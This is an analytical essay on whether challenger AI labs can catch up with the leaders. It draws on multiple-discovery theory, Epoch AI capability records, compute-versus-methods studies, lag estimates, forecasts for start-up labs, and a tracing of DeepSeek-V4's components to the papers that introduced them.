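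A larger study, *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), supports part of Merton's theory. Li, Lin and Wu selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same work as multiples. Merton had expected multiples to follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups of discoverers are extremely rare. Li and colleagues found more of these large groups than his model allows, both in their sample and in Merton's own 264 cases. If AI is similar, we can't infer much about any particular idea from an average rate of rediscovery.

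Li and colleagues still take their results as support for Merton's main claim that breakthroughs are inevitable. That seems too strong, because two papers can displace the same work without containing the same discovery, and they may not be independent. One of their examples is the structure of DNA. In 1953, a paper by James Watson and Francis Crick and another by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both displaced an incorrect model, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

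Scientists who lose touch provide a more direct test, because neither side can give up on a problem after hearing that the other has solved it. Clancy describes two cases. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides largely stopped reading each other's work, and the topics of their papers drifted further apart every year. If discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept finding the same things. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

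Merton (1963) qualifies his boldest claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, saying that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are still poorly understood. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton warns that if a funder cuts the number of people working on a problem, its solution may no longer be inevitable, at least for some time.

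His warning matters for the example because the example removes all the outside labs at once. Many of the people who might have rediscovered one outside lab's idea work at another outside lab, so they would be gone too. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be left to look for what the outside labs would have found, whereas the whole rest of the field could still look if a single university group closed. So a forecaster should assume that one lab's ideas are easier to replace than those of all the outside labs together.

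The leading labs' unpublished research would help show how replaceable these ideas are. If Google's internal records showed that its staff already had a working version of a method when a university published it, that would mean the university had saved Google little or no time. Methods that one company has kept secret would also help, since the time other labs took to find them unaided directly measures how long labs go without an idea when nobody publishes it. The companies hold most of both kinds of evidence and have little reason to publish it.

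## Can labs behind the leaders catch up?

Labs behind the leaders often reach the level the leaders were at several months earlier, but they overtake them much less often. OpenAI and Anthropic both started well behind Google and later passed it, but no new company has taken the lead since Anthropic did in February 2024.

### Who has held the record

Only three companies held the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and August 2026, when the data end.

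| Period | Record-holder | Models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 – Feb 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| Feb – Apr 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| Apr – Jun 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| Jun – Sep 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| Sep 2024 – Mar 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 142.7 |
| Mar – Apr 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| Apr – Nov 2025 | OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
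| Nov – Dec 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| Dec 2025 – Jun 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| From Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

OpenAI held the record for about 82% of that time, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 3%.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. This turnover can overstate how open the lead is to other labs, because the leading lab sometimes replaces its own model. Epoch AI's later data also contain 17 changes, and in eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model.

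Some of the nine changes in which company led were by margins too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, when each score had a margin of error of several points. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the table above, but it was 0.3 points behind in an edition of the scores that Epoch AI used a couple of months earlier. So the order of the three companies is often uncertain. It is clearer that no other company has led, though xAI's Grok 4 came close.

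### How OpenAI and Anthropic caught up

For the years before 2023, a forecaster can compare training runs instead. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) tracked the largest run that each major company had announced. Google's labs led for much of the 2010s. OpenAI, founded in 2015, soon matched the compute behind DeepMind's Go-playing systems, and by 2023 it held the record with GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic, founded in 2021, trained Claude 2 two years later with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's compute and more than half of the 7 × 10^24 used for Google's PaLM 2.

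OpenAI caught up with Google by scaling up its training runs faster for years. Google's largest run grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years, or 4.3-fold a year, while OpenAI's grew about a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year.

The table below shows how a forecaster would have done by always betting that the current leader would still be leading three years later. It uses published training runs up to 2022 and Epoch AI's index for 2025. It counts DeepMind as part of Google, which has owned it since 2014.

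| Starting year | Leader at the start | Leader three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google | Google |
| 2019 | Google | Google, though OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and not yet released it |
| 2022 | Google, with the same doubt about GPT-4 | OpenAI, for all but 39 days of 2025 |

The bet wins twice and loses once. Counting GPT-4 from its training date gives the same score, but the losing bet is then the one made in 2019. Three trials are too few to estimate a rate, but the company that won in 2025 was first or second in 2022, so a forecaster who had named the top two companies instead of one would have been right.

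Longer forecasts would have been less accurate. In 2016 OpenAI was about a year old, and few people would have picked it to lead in 2023. In 2019 nobody could have picked Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, but it took the record less than five years later.

These two successes are also a biased sample, because companies that tried and failed are easy to forget. Meta has trained very large models for years, but Cottier and colleagues found that it consistently trailed. It came closest in May 2022, with about a sixth of the record compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also had unusual help. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft from 2019, and Anthropic started with many former OpenAI staff.

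Repeating what OpenAI did would be harder now. Suppose a challenger has a tenth of a leader's training compute, and the leader's is growing five-fold a year. To catch up in three years, the challenger would need to increase its compute 10.8-fold a year, or 1,250-fold in total. OpenAI kept up nearly that pace for six years, but it started from training runs that were tiny by today's standards.

### How much of a lead is compute?

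A challenger could overtake the leading labs with one good idea or a few of their former employees if their lead comes from secret methods, but it would also need their budget if the lead comes from compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these explanations using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

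They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated the size of four influences on each model's score:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps the equation from predicting scores above 100%. The period effect covers methods that spread through the field. The developer effect covers what one company does consistently better or worse than others, and the remainder is specific to the model.

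The 0.79 means that ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Mertens and colleagues also use it to convert the other effects into compute. The period effect for the last part of their data is 0.69, and 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) is 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in late 2024 to get the same score.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains 14%, and 47% is unexplained. Compute matters far more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance differences to it. The best model in the first part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while unexplained factors specific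 to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3.

That calculation probably overstates compute's contribution. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model from a company known for very large training runs, is only 5 × 10^26. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the odd-looking −1.3 shrinks to −0.5. The calculation also starts from Llama 2 70B, which wasn't really the frontier in 2023. GPT-4 came out four months earlier and scores nearly 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

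Even after that correction, compute is the largest influence by a wide margin. Mertens and colleagues get the same ranking when they drop the models with estimated figures and when they use a test of difficult mathematics. On that test, compute explains about three quarters of a top model's performance.

Methods make a very large difference below the frontier. Compared with small developers, Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much out of their compute, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop.

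Some of Microsoft's and Nvidia's apparent efficiency may come from training small models on the output of larger ones. The equation counts only the small model's own compute and leaves out the compute someone used earlier to train the larger model.

Models from the same company also varied widely. One at the 90th percentile made 41 times better use of its compute than one at the 10th. If the spread is roughly the same above and below the median, a 90th-percentile model makes about six times better use of its compute than a median one. A well-funded challenger therefore has some chance of getting lucky, but the leaders can get lucky too, and they can afford more attempts.

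The data stop in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute those models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, compute became less dominant at the frontier but remained the largest factor. Most of the progress in the record table above came from reasoning models, so the study's percentages shouldn't be applied to 2026 unchanged.

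Compute alone doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which was released a month later and scored higher.

### How far behind are the followers?

The next table gives the best score each of seven labs had reached by mid-August 2026, when the record was 162. A lab's lag is the time between the release of the latest record-setting model it had matched and the release of the lab's own model. The scores come from Epoch AI, rounded to whole points.

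| Lab | Best model | Score | Latest record it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157 | GPT-5.3 Codex, Feb 2026 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex, Feb 2026 | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156 | GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | 8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | 8 months |
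| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152 | GPT-5 Pro, Oct 2025 | 8 months |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 11 months |

Differences of a month or two in this table mean little, because records rise in jumps and the scores have margins of error of two or three points either way. xAI missed the score of GPT-5.3 Codex by less than a tenth of a point, and matching it would have cut xAI's lag from eight months to six.

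Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, with closed ones. Since January, the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate the gap.

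Developers tend to claim smaller gaps than independent measurements show. DeepSeek put the first version of V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, that version was ten months behind, because it had not matched any record set after June 2025.

Labs behind the leaders aren't steadily catching up. Meta was about two months behind in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, more than nine months behind in April 2025 with Llama 4, and is now eight months behind. xAI fell from three months behind with Grok 4 to eight with Grok 4.6, although it released several models in between. Some labs are much further behind. Mistral's best model of April 2026 still scored below o1, which dates from December 2024.

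A follower's lag in months can also shrink when its gap in points does not. An 8-point gap takes 16 months to cover at 6 points a year, but seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen nearly twice as fast since around April 2024, so the same gap in points now equals a much shorter lag in months.

All of these lags are measured between public releases, so they can understate the lead. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had a model called Mythos that it had not released to the public, and a follower that compared itself only with public models would have missed it. Transformer reported that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested GPT-5.5 was similar to Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out cyberattacks.

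### Why a short lag is weak evidence

A lab behind the leaders has advantages that it loses once it catches up. It knows that a result is possible, it can read what the leaders and others have published, and it can learn directly from the leaders' models.

That last method is called distillation. The follower sends a leading model many questions, collects the answers, along with the working if the model shows it, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheap compared with discovering how to get good answers in the first place, since the leader has already paid for the failed experiments. But the follower gets examples only of what the leading model can already do, so it has no answers to copy for problems that no existing model can solve.

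The size of the lags fits this explanation. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage over China at about ten times the compute and about seven months of capability. With training compute growing five-fold a year, a tenfold shortage should mean a lag of about 17 months. Chinese labs have somehow made up the other ten months. Copying is one possible reason and better engineering is another, and the lag can't tell a forecaster which. (The tenfold figure is also for whole countries, and the ratio between two particular training runs may be quite different.)

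Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored within two points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, used about 11 times as much training compute.

A lab that relies on distillation could still overtake the leaders. In programming and mathematics, it can check answers automatically, keep only the correct ones and then train its model on harder problems. It could use distillation to get within a few months of the frontier and its own compute to close the remaining gap, but most followers lack that compute. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been an obstacle.

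Google's experience in 2026 shows that a lab's lag alone is a poor guide to whether it will catch up. In mid-August, Google's best score on Epoch AI's index was 157, a fraction of a point below Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the latest record-setting model that either company had matched was GPT-5.3 Codex. By November, Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon and briefly held first place on Artificial Analysis' index, while Moonshot had no such model. A forecaster looking only at the August scores would have judged the two companies equally likely to take the lead.

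### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues made a serious argument that developers with a small, fixed budget will catch up with richer labs. No model can score more than 100% on an ordinary test, so as the leaders approach that ceiling, each extra dollar improves their scores less. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and better methods keep raising everyone else's scores.

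*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper by a team that includes Gundlach, shows that the argument depends on the measure used. It proves that the gap always closes eventually if the measure has an upper limit. Without a limit, and provided the growth is well behaved, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is very slow growth, since going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP raises the double logarithm by about 3%.

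A calculation with invented growth rates shows how two measures of the same models can give conflicting results. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows fifteen-fold a year. The follower's grows three-fold, only from better chips and methods, because its spending is constant. Both start with a 10% chance of failing at a standard step of work. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, and a longer task is just more steps in a row.

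| Years from now | Follower's failure rate | Leader's failure rate | Gap in percentage points | Leader's longest task, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | the same |
| 2 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 2.8 | 1.7 times as long |
| 4 | 5.1% | 1.9% | 3.2 | 2.7 times as long |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.15% | 1.7 | 12 times as long |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.002% | 0.3 | 140 times as long |

The follower loses ground on failure rates for about four years and then catches up, but it falls further behind every year on the length of task its models can complete. METR's time horizon measures task length. Epoch AI's index probably behaves the same way, since work on scales of this type finds that they rise with the logarithm of compute and have no fixed ceiling.

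In chess, poorer developers have caught up with the leaders for users who only want to beat humans. The best engines keep improving and would beat a cheap one almost every time, but any budget smartphone can now run an engine that beats the world champion.

General AI is a fixed standard, more like beating the champion than being the best engine. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that many labs behind the leaders will eventually meet it, but much less reason to expect that one of them will meet it first. In the example above, the follower reaches every failure rate later than the leader, including any low enough to count as general AI.

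The order of labs could still change if leaders stopped increasing their spending. Fogelson and colleagues note that exponential growth in compute needs revenue to keep pace, and that if it doesn't, the gap in compute may shrink. Mertens and colleagues also doubt that compute can keep growing at its past rate. If that growth slowed, more of the progress would have to come from better methods, and a lab with excellent methods and a modest budget would have a better chance than it has had since 2023. But leaders that keep their methods secret would slow the shared progress that poorer labs rely on.

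### Forecasts for six challengers

FutureSearch has made the most specific forecasts of when challenger labs will reach the frontier. It counts a lab as having a frontier model if one of its models ranks in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, credible reporting and independent experts must establish that its model is in that class. The dates below are when FutureSearch gives each lab a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having a frontier model.

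| Lab | 10% | 50% | 90% | Median compute at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Nov 2027 | Apr 2031 | Jul 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | Jun 2028 | Oct 2031 | never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines | Jul 2028 | Jan 2032 | Jun 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Aug 2029 | Oct 2036 | never | 0.16 gigawatts |
| Discovery Loop | Jun 2029 | Jan 2038 | never | 0.21 gigawatts |
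| AMI Labs | Sep 2030 | Jun 2039 | never | 0.028 gigawatts |

Reflection AI builds open-weight models, and AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's start-up, is betting against language models. "Never" means FutureSearch gives the lab at least a 10% chance of not getting there at all.

The dates are late mainly because these labs have less compute than the leaders. Thinking Machines, the best-supplied of the six, can expect just under a gigawatt by the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten gigawatts. Safe Superintelligence comes first partly because Nvidia invested $5 billion in it in July and gave it priority access to its next generation of chips, which the companies say will raise its compute tenfold. Reflection AI rents its computers for $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Its first model, released in October, scored 30 on Artificial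 Analysis' index, when fifth place required 54. The top score in November was 65, according to PYMNTS.

Compute can't fully explain the forecast dates, because Reflection AI has the second-earliest median and the second-lowest compute. FutureSearch says Reflection's date is early partly because the lab publishes its models, so outsiders will be able to see when it succeeds. The late dates for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs partly reflect how long their unusual systems may take to appear on a leaderboard. These dates are forecasts of when outsiders will recognise that a lab has a frontier model, which may be after the lab builds it.

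The definition is also hard to meet when the leaders each release several models. Kimi K3 came ninth on Epoch AI's index in August, behind eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it wouldn't have qualified if "top five" means the five best models. Moonshot was third among labs, however, so it would have been in the top five if the term refers to labs.

April 2031, the earliest median in the table, is probably too late an estimate for the first of the six labs, because the earliest of several uncertain dates usually comes before any of their medians. Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives Safe Superintelligence a 26% chance of having a frontier model by March 2029, Reflection AI 19% and Thinking Machines 18%. If their chances are independent, the probability that none of the three has one by then is 0.74 × 0.81 × 0.82, or about a half, which puts the median date for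 the first of them in early 2029, two years sooner. If they all depend on the same things, such as the supply of Nvidia's chips, the date stays close to 2031.

These forecasts all come from one company, FutureSearch, and nobody has been able to test them yet. FutureSearch helped write the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027* and expects superhuman AI around 2031, so it isn't neutral about whether start-ups have time to catch up. It also predicted how many senior people each lab will have hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by August 2027. Its median forecasts range from 2 for AMI Labs to 14 for Reflection AI. These will be the first of its forecasts that anyone can check, but a lab could hire 14 senior people and still lack the compute to make use of them.

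## How much do leading models owe to ideas from elsewhere?

In the earlier example of labs that supply ideas, better methods triple effective compute each year and outside labs supply 40% of the gain. The tripling is realistic, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to four-fold a year. The 40% was only an illustration, but a forecaster can look for a real figure by listing a model's components and finding out who first published each one.

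OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reveal too little about their best models for anyone to trace where the ideas in them came from. DeepSeek reveals much more. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, and cites earlier papers for most of their parts.

### The parts of DeepSeek-V4

The table traces eleven parts to the papers that introduced them. It leaves out the parts DeepSeek designed for V4. The last column roughly summarizes what each employer mainly did, or said it was trying to do, when the paper came out.

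| Component | What it does | First paper | Employer | Employer's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets the model draw on whichever earlier words matter most | Vaswani and others, 2017 | Google | Search and advertising, plus broad AI research |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few sections of a large network for each word | Shazeer and others, 2017 | Google, with Jagiellonian University | Search and advertising, plus broad AI research |
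| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model reads long texts | Shazeer, 2019 | Google | Search and advertising, plus broad AI research |
| SwiGLU | Controls which signals pass through each layer | Shazeer, 2020 | Google | Search and advertising, plus broad AI research |
| RMSNorm (normalisation) | Keeps signals at a steady size between layers | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | Academic research, mainly on translation |
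| Rotary position embeddings | Show the model how far apart two words are | Su and others, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | Customer-service chatbots |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several words ahead | Gloeckle and others, 2024 | Meta | Social media and, from 2024, general intelligence |
| Hyper-connections | Widen the path that carries information between layers | Zhu and others, 2024 | ByteDance | Apps such as TikTok, and its own language models |
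| Muon (optimiser) | Decides how to adjust the parameters after each training step | Jordan and others, 2024 | Independent researcher and collaborators | Training a small model as fast as possible |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | Has the model try a problem several times and rewards the better attempts | Shao and others, 2024 | DeepSeek, with Chinese universities | General intelligence |
| On-policy distillation | Merges specialist models into one by having them grade its answers | Gu and others, 2023 | Tsinghua University and Microsoft | Academic research; software and cloud services |

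Four of the eleven ideas came from Google, and none came from any other company that leads today. Noam Shazeer wrote two of the four papers alone and co-wrote the other two. He left Google in 2021 to found a start-up and returned in 2024. A forecaster who credits Google with these ideas is therefore partly crediting one person, who could have had his next idea somewhere else.

The answer also depends on how far back the forecaster looks. The Transformer builds on attention, which researchers at the University of Montreal introduced in 2014. Academics at MIT and Toronto described a mixture of experts in 1991. The Muon optimizer uses a technique that the Soviet mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Almost everything in AI comes from a university if you go back far enough, but knowing this is little help in forecasting the next five years.

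DeepSeek isn't a leading lab, and it may borrow more than the leaders do. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released for anyone to download in August 2025, offer a rare look at how a leading lab builds its models. They use RMSNorm and rotary position embeddings, and they handle long texts with YaRN, a method from the University of Geneva and two open-source groups, Nous Research and EleutherAI. So at least one leading lab builds models with methods from a chatbot company and from volunteers. But OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of models it was giving away.

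### Two counts of who invented what

Barnett (2025) compiled a longer list in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors. It contains 36 methods that the developers used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Seven of the methods came from universities. Another seven came from Google, one from OpenAI and none from Anthropic, so today's leading labs supplied eight, or 22%. Most of the rest came from Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia.

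Cottier and colleagues did a similar exercise in 2023 and found Google far ahead. They took methods from a survey of large language models and credited each to the earliest paper they could find that introduced it. Then they checked which methods appeared in each of the ten largest language models with public documentation. Google, not counting DeepMind, had introduced 14 of the 26 methods, and those 14 appeared 55 times across the ten models. OpenAI's five methods appeared 19 times, and Meta's three appeared 13 times.

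The two counts disagree largely because they include different kinds of methods. Cottier and colleagues left out methods that came only from universities, such as Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers. Barnett's 36 methods include 16 that make training run faster or spread it over many chips. Microsoft and Nvidia do a lot of that work, and the earlier list includes very little of it.

The choice of models also affects the count. Google and DeepMind built four of Cottier's ten models, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. (DeepSeek invented five of the 17 methods he lists for DeepSeek-V3.) None of the ten came from OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because Cottier and colleagues had too little public information to include GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Their count covers what companies were building with up to June 2023, so it can't show who supplies the leaders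 with ideas now.

### What universities contribute

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares research teams staffed entirely by universities with teams staffed entirely by companies. In 2022, company teams produced 25 of the well-known models that had the best results in language or vision when they came out, and university teams produced two.

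University papers were more novel, though. The study measured novelty by whether a paper cites combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together, and in 2020 the median university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper.

A paper can be novel in this sense without being useful to a leading lab. One of the study's examples of highly unusual work applies Bayesian neural networks to uncertain labels on chest X-rays, which may be useful in medicine but is unlikely to bring AGI closer. Company teams also tended to cite other company teams, so some useful university work may never reach the people who could try it on a large model.

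None of these counts includes what universities contribute through their graduates. Liang and colleagues point out that most company researchers trained at universities. If a leading lab had to do without universities, the lack of new researchers might well hurt it more than the lack of new papers.

### A few ideas did most of the work

A simple count of methods gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor memory saving. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead tried to measure how much compute each method saves. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the source of that gain.

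The researchers first changed one method at a time in a small Transformer and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same result. Most of the methods saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.

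They found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It was about eightfold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one, and they estimate it at 77-fold for 2017 compute levels. By extending the trend to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The table shows each share as a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

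| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Google |
| More training data for each parameter | 3.7-fold | 16% | DeepMind |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% | Various |

Google owns DeepMind, so one of today's leading companies introduced the changes behind 88% of the gain. Crediting outside labs with everything else would give them a share of only 12%, and some of that came from leading labs too. Gundlach and colleagues leave a 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000. Crediting outside labs with all of that gap as well would raise their share to 28%. With a share of 12% or 28% instead of 40%, the outside labs in the earlier example would save between one and a half and four months over five years, instead of a little over five months.

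These shares rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 55,000 times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two designs' growth rates 25% larger or smaller, the two large changes still supplied most of the gain.

The estimate also leaves out better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience, admittedly without detailed evidence, that data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. If that is right, a list of published methods misses much of what makes a model good. Outside labs contribute data too, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a public dataset whose creators claim a tenfold gain in efficiency. But a company can keep its data secret more easily than its ideas, which staff can take with them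 when they leave.

The estimate stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite another estimate, that the change to reasoning models had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI released the first of those models, so including them would probably raise the leaders' share further.

The share of past ideas that came from elsewhere is still a poor guide to the future share. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixtures of experts improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but has only a fixed twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. The Transformer, which Google invented, is already in every leading model, so it can't be the source of the next improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats gains of this kind as weak evidence against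 projecting past algorithmic progress forward.

### Could a small group have afforded the experiments?

Barnett also estimated how much compute each method on his list took to develop, by adding up the compute used to train every model in the method's original paper. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, a more recent Nvidia chip, could do that in just over a day at 40% of its top speed. A quarter of the methods took almost no compute, mainly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculations and don't need a full training run to test.

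Barnett finds that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. About half were also possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. But a small research group faces both limits, and some methods for spreading training over many chips need hundreds of chips to test. About 14 of the 36 methods, or 39%, meet both limits if these are set at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and eight H100s.

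The experiments are using more compute. Among the methods that took a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. All eight methods from 2024 took more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and seven took at least 6.6 × 10^22. Meta's experiments on multi-token prediction took 3.85 × 10^23, which would take eight H100s nearly four years.

Meta and DeepSeek developed seven of the eight 2024 methods on Barnett's list themselves, but the list is biased against recent work by small groups, because a developer can use its own idea at once, while an outsider's idea takes longer to get into a large model. For example, Keller Jordan developed Muon that year on a machine with eight H100s. It isn't on the list because DeepSeek-V3 didn't use it, but DeepSeek-V4 does.

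Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, which can cost far more than the successful ones. A university group that could have afforded the final experiments for the Transformer might not have been able to afford everything its inventors tried first.

### Proving that an idea works at scale

Ideas often need more work after they are published. After Jordan used Muon successfully on small models, Moonshot tested it on much larger ones, added a way to stop the parameters from growing too large and adjusted the size of each training step. DeepSeek adopted both changes, added one of its own and still used an older optimiser for some parts of V4. An origin table lists Muon as an independent researcher's idea, but without the later work it might have remained a way to train small models quickly.

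ByteDance's hyper-connections needed a more serious repair before DeepSeek could use them in a model of this size. Hyper-connections let a model carry several streams of information from layer to layer and mix them along the way, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It therefore forced the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to one in every row and column, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. Even after considerable engineering work, the repaired version adds 6.7% to the time of one stage of training.

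A small lab may not know which of its ideas are good. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefit grows with compute can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and that some methods might make a small model worse and a large one better. A lab with eight chips would probably abandon such a method, or publish a paper that few people read. A leading lab could test it at large scale, and would gain more from it if it worked.

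A forecaster should therefore split the credit between the inventor and the lab that did the testing. Crediting only the inventor overstates the importance of outside labs, but the leaders don't deserve all the credit either, because Moonshot and DeepSeek did much of this testing, and a leading lab can read their results for free.

### What secrecy hides

Counts of published ideas miss any that the leading labs have invented but not published. OpenAI described GPT-3's size, design and training data in its 2020 paper, but withheld all of these in its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

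Suppose a leading model uses Barnett's 36 methods plus 20 that its developer invented and never published. Outside labs supplied 28 of the 36 (78%), but only 28 of all 56 (50%). The 20 is a guess, and nobody outside the company can measure the real number. As leaders publish less, outside labs will seem to supply a larger share of the ideas even if nothing else changes.

Reinforcement learning shows how misleading this can be. In the table above, DeepSeek gets the credit for GRPO. But OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek published the method behind its own reasoning model, R1. GRPO is a variation on a method that OpenAI published in 2017, when it was more open. Researchers outside OpenAI learned a great deal from the R1 paper, but they can't tell how much of it OpenAI already knew.

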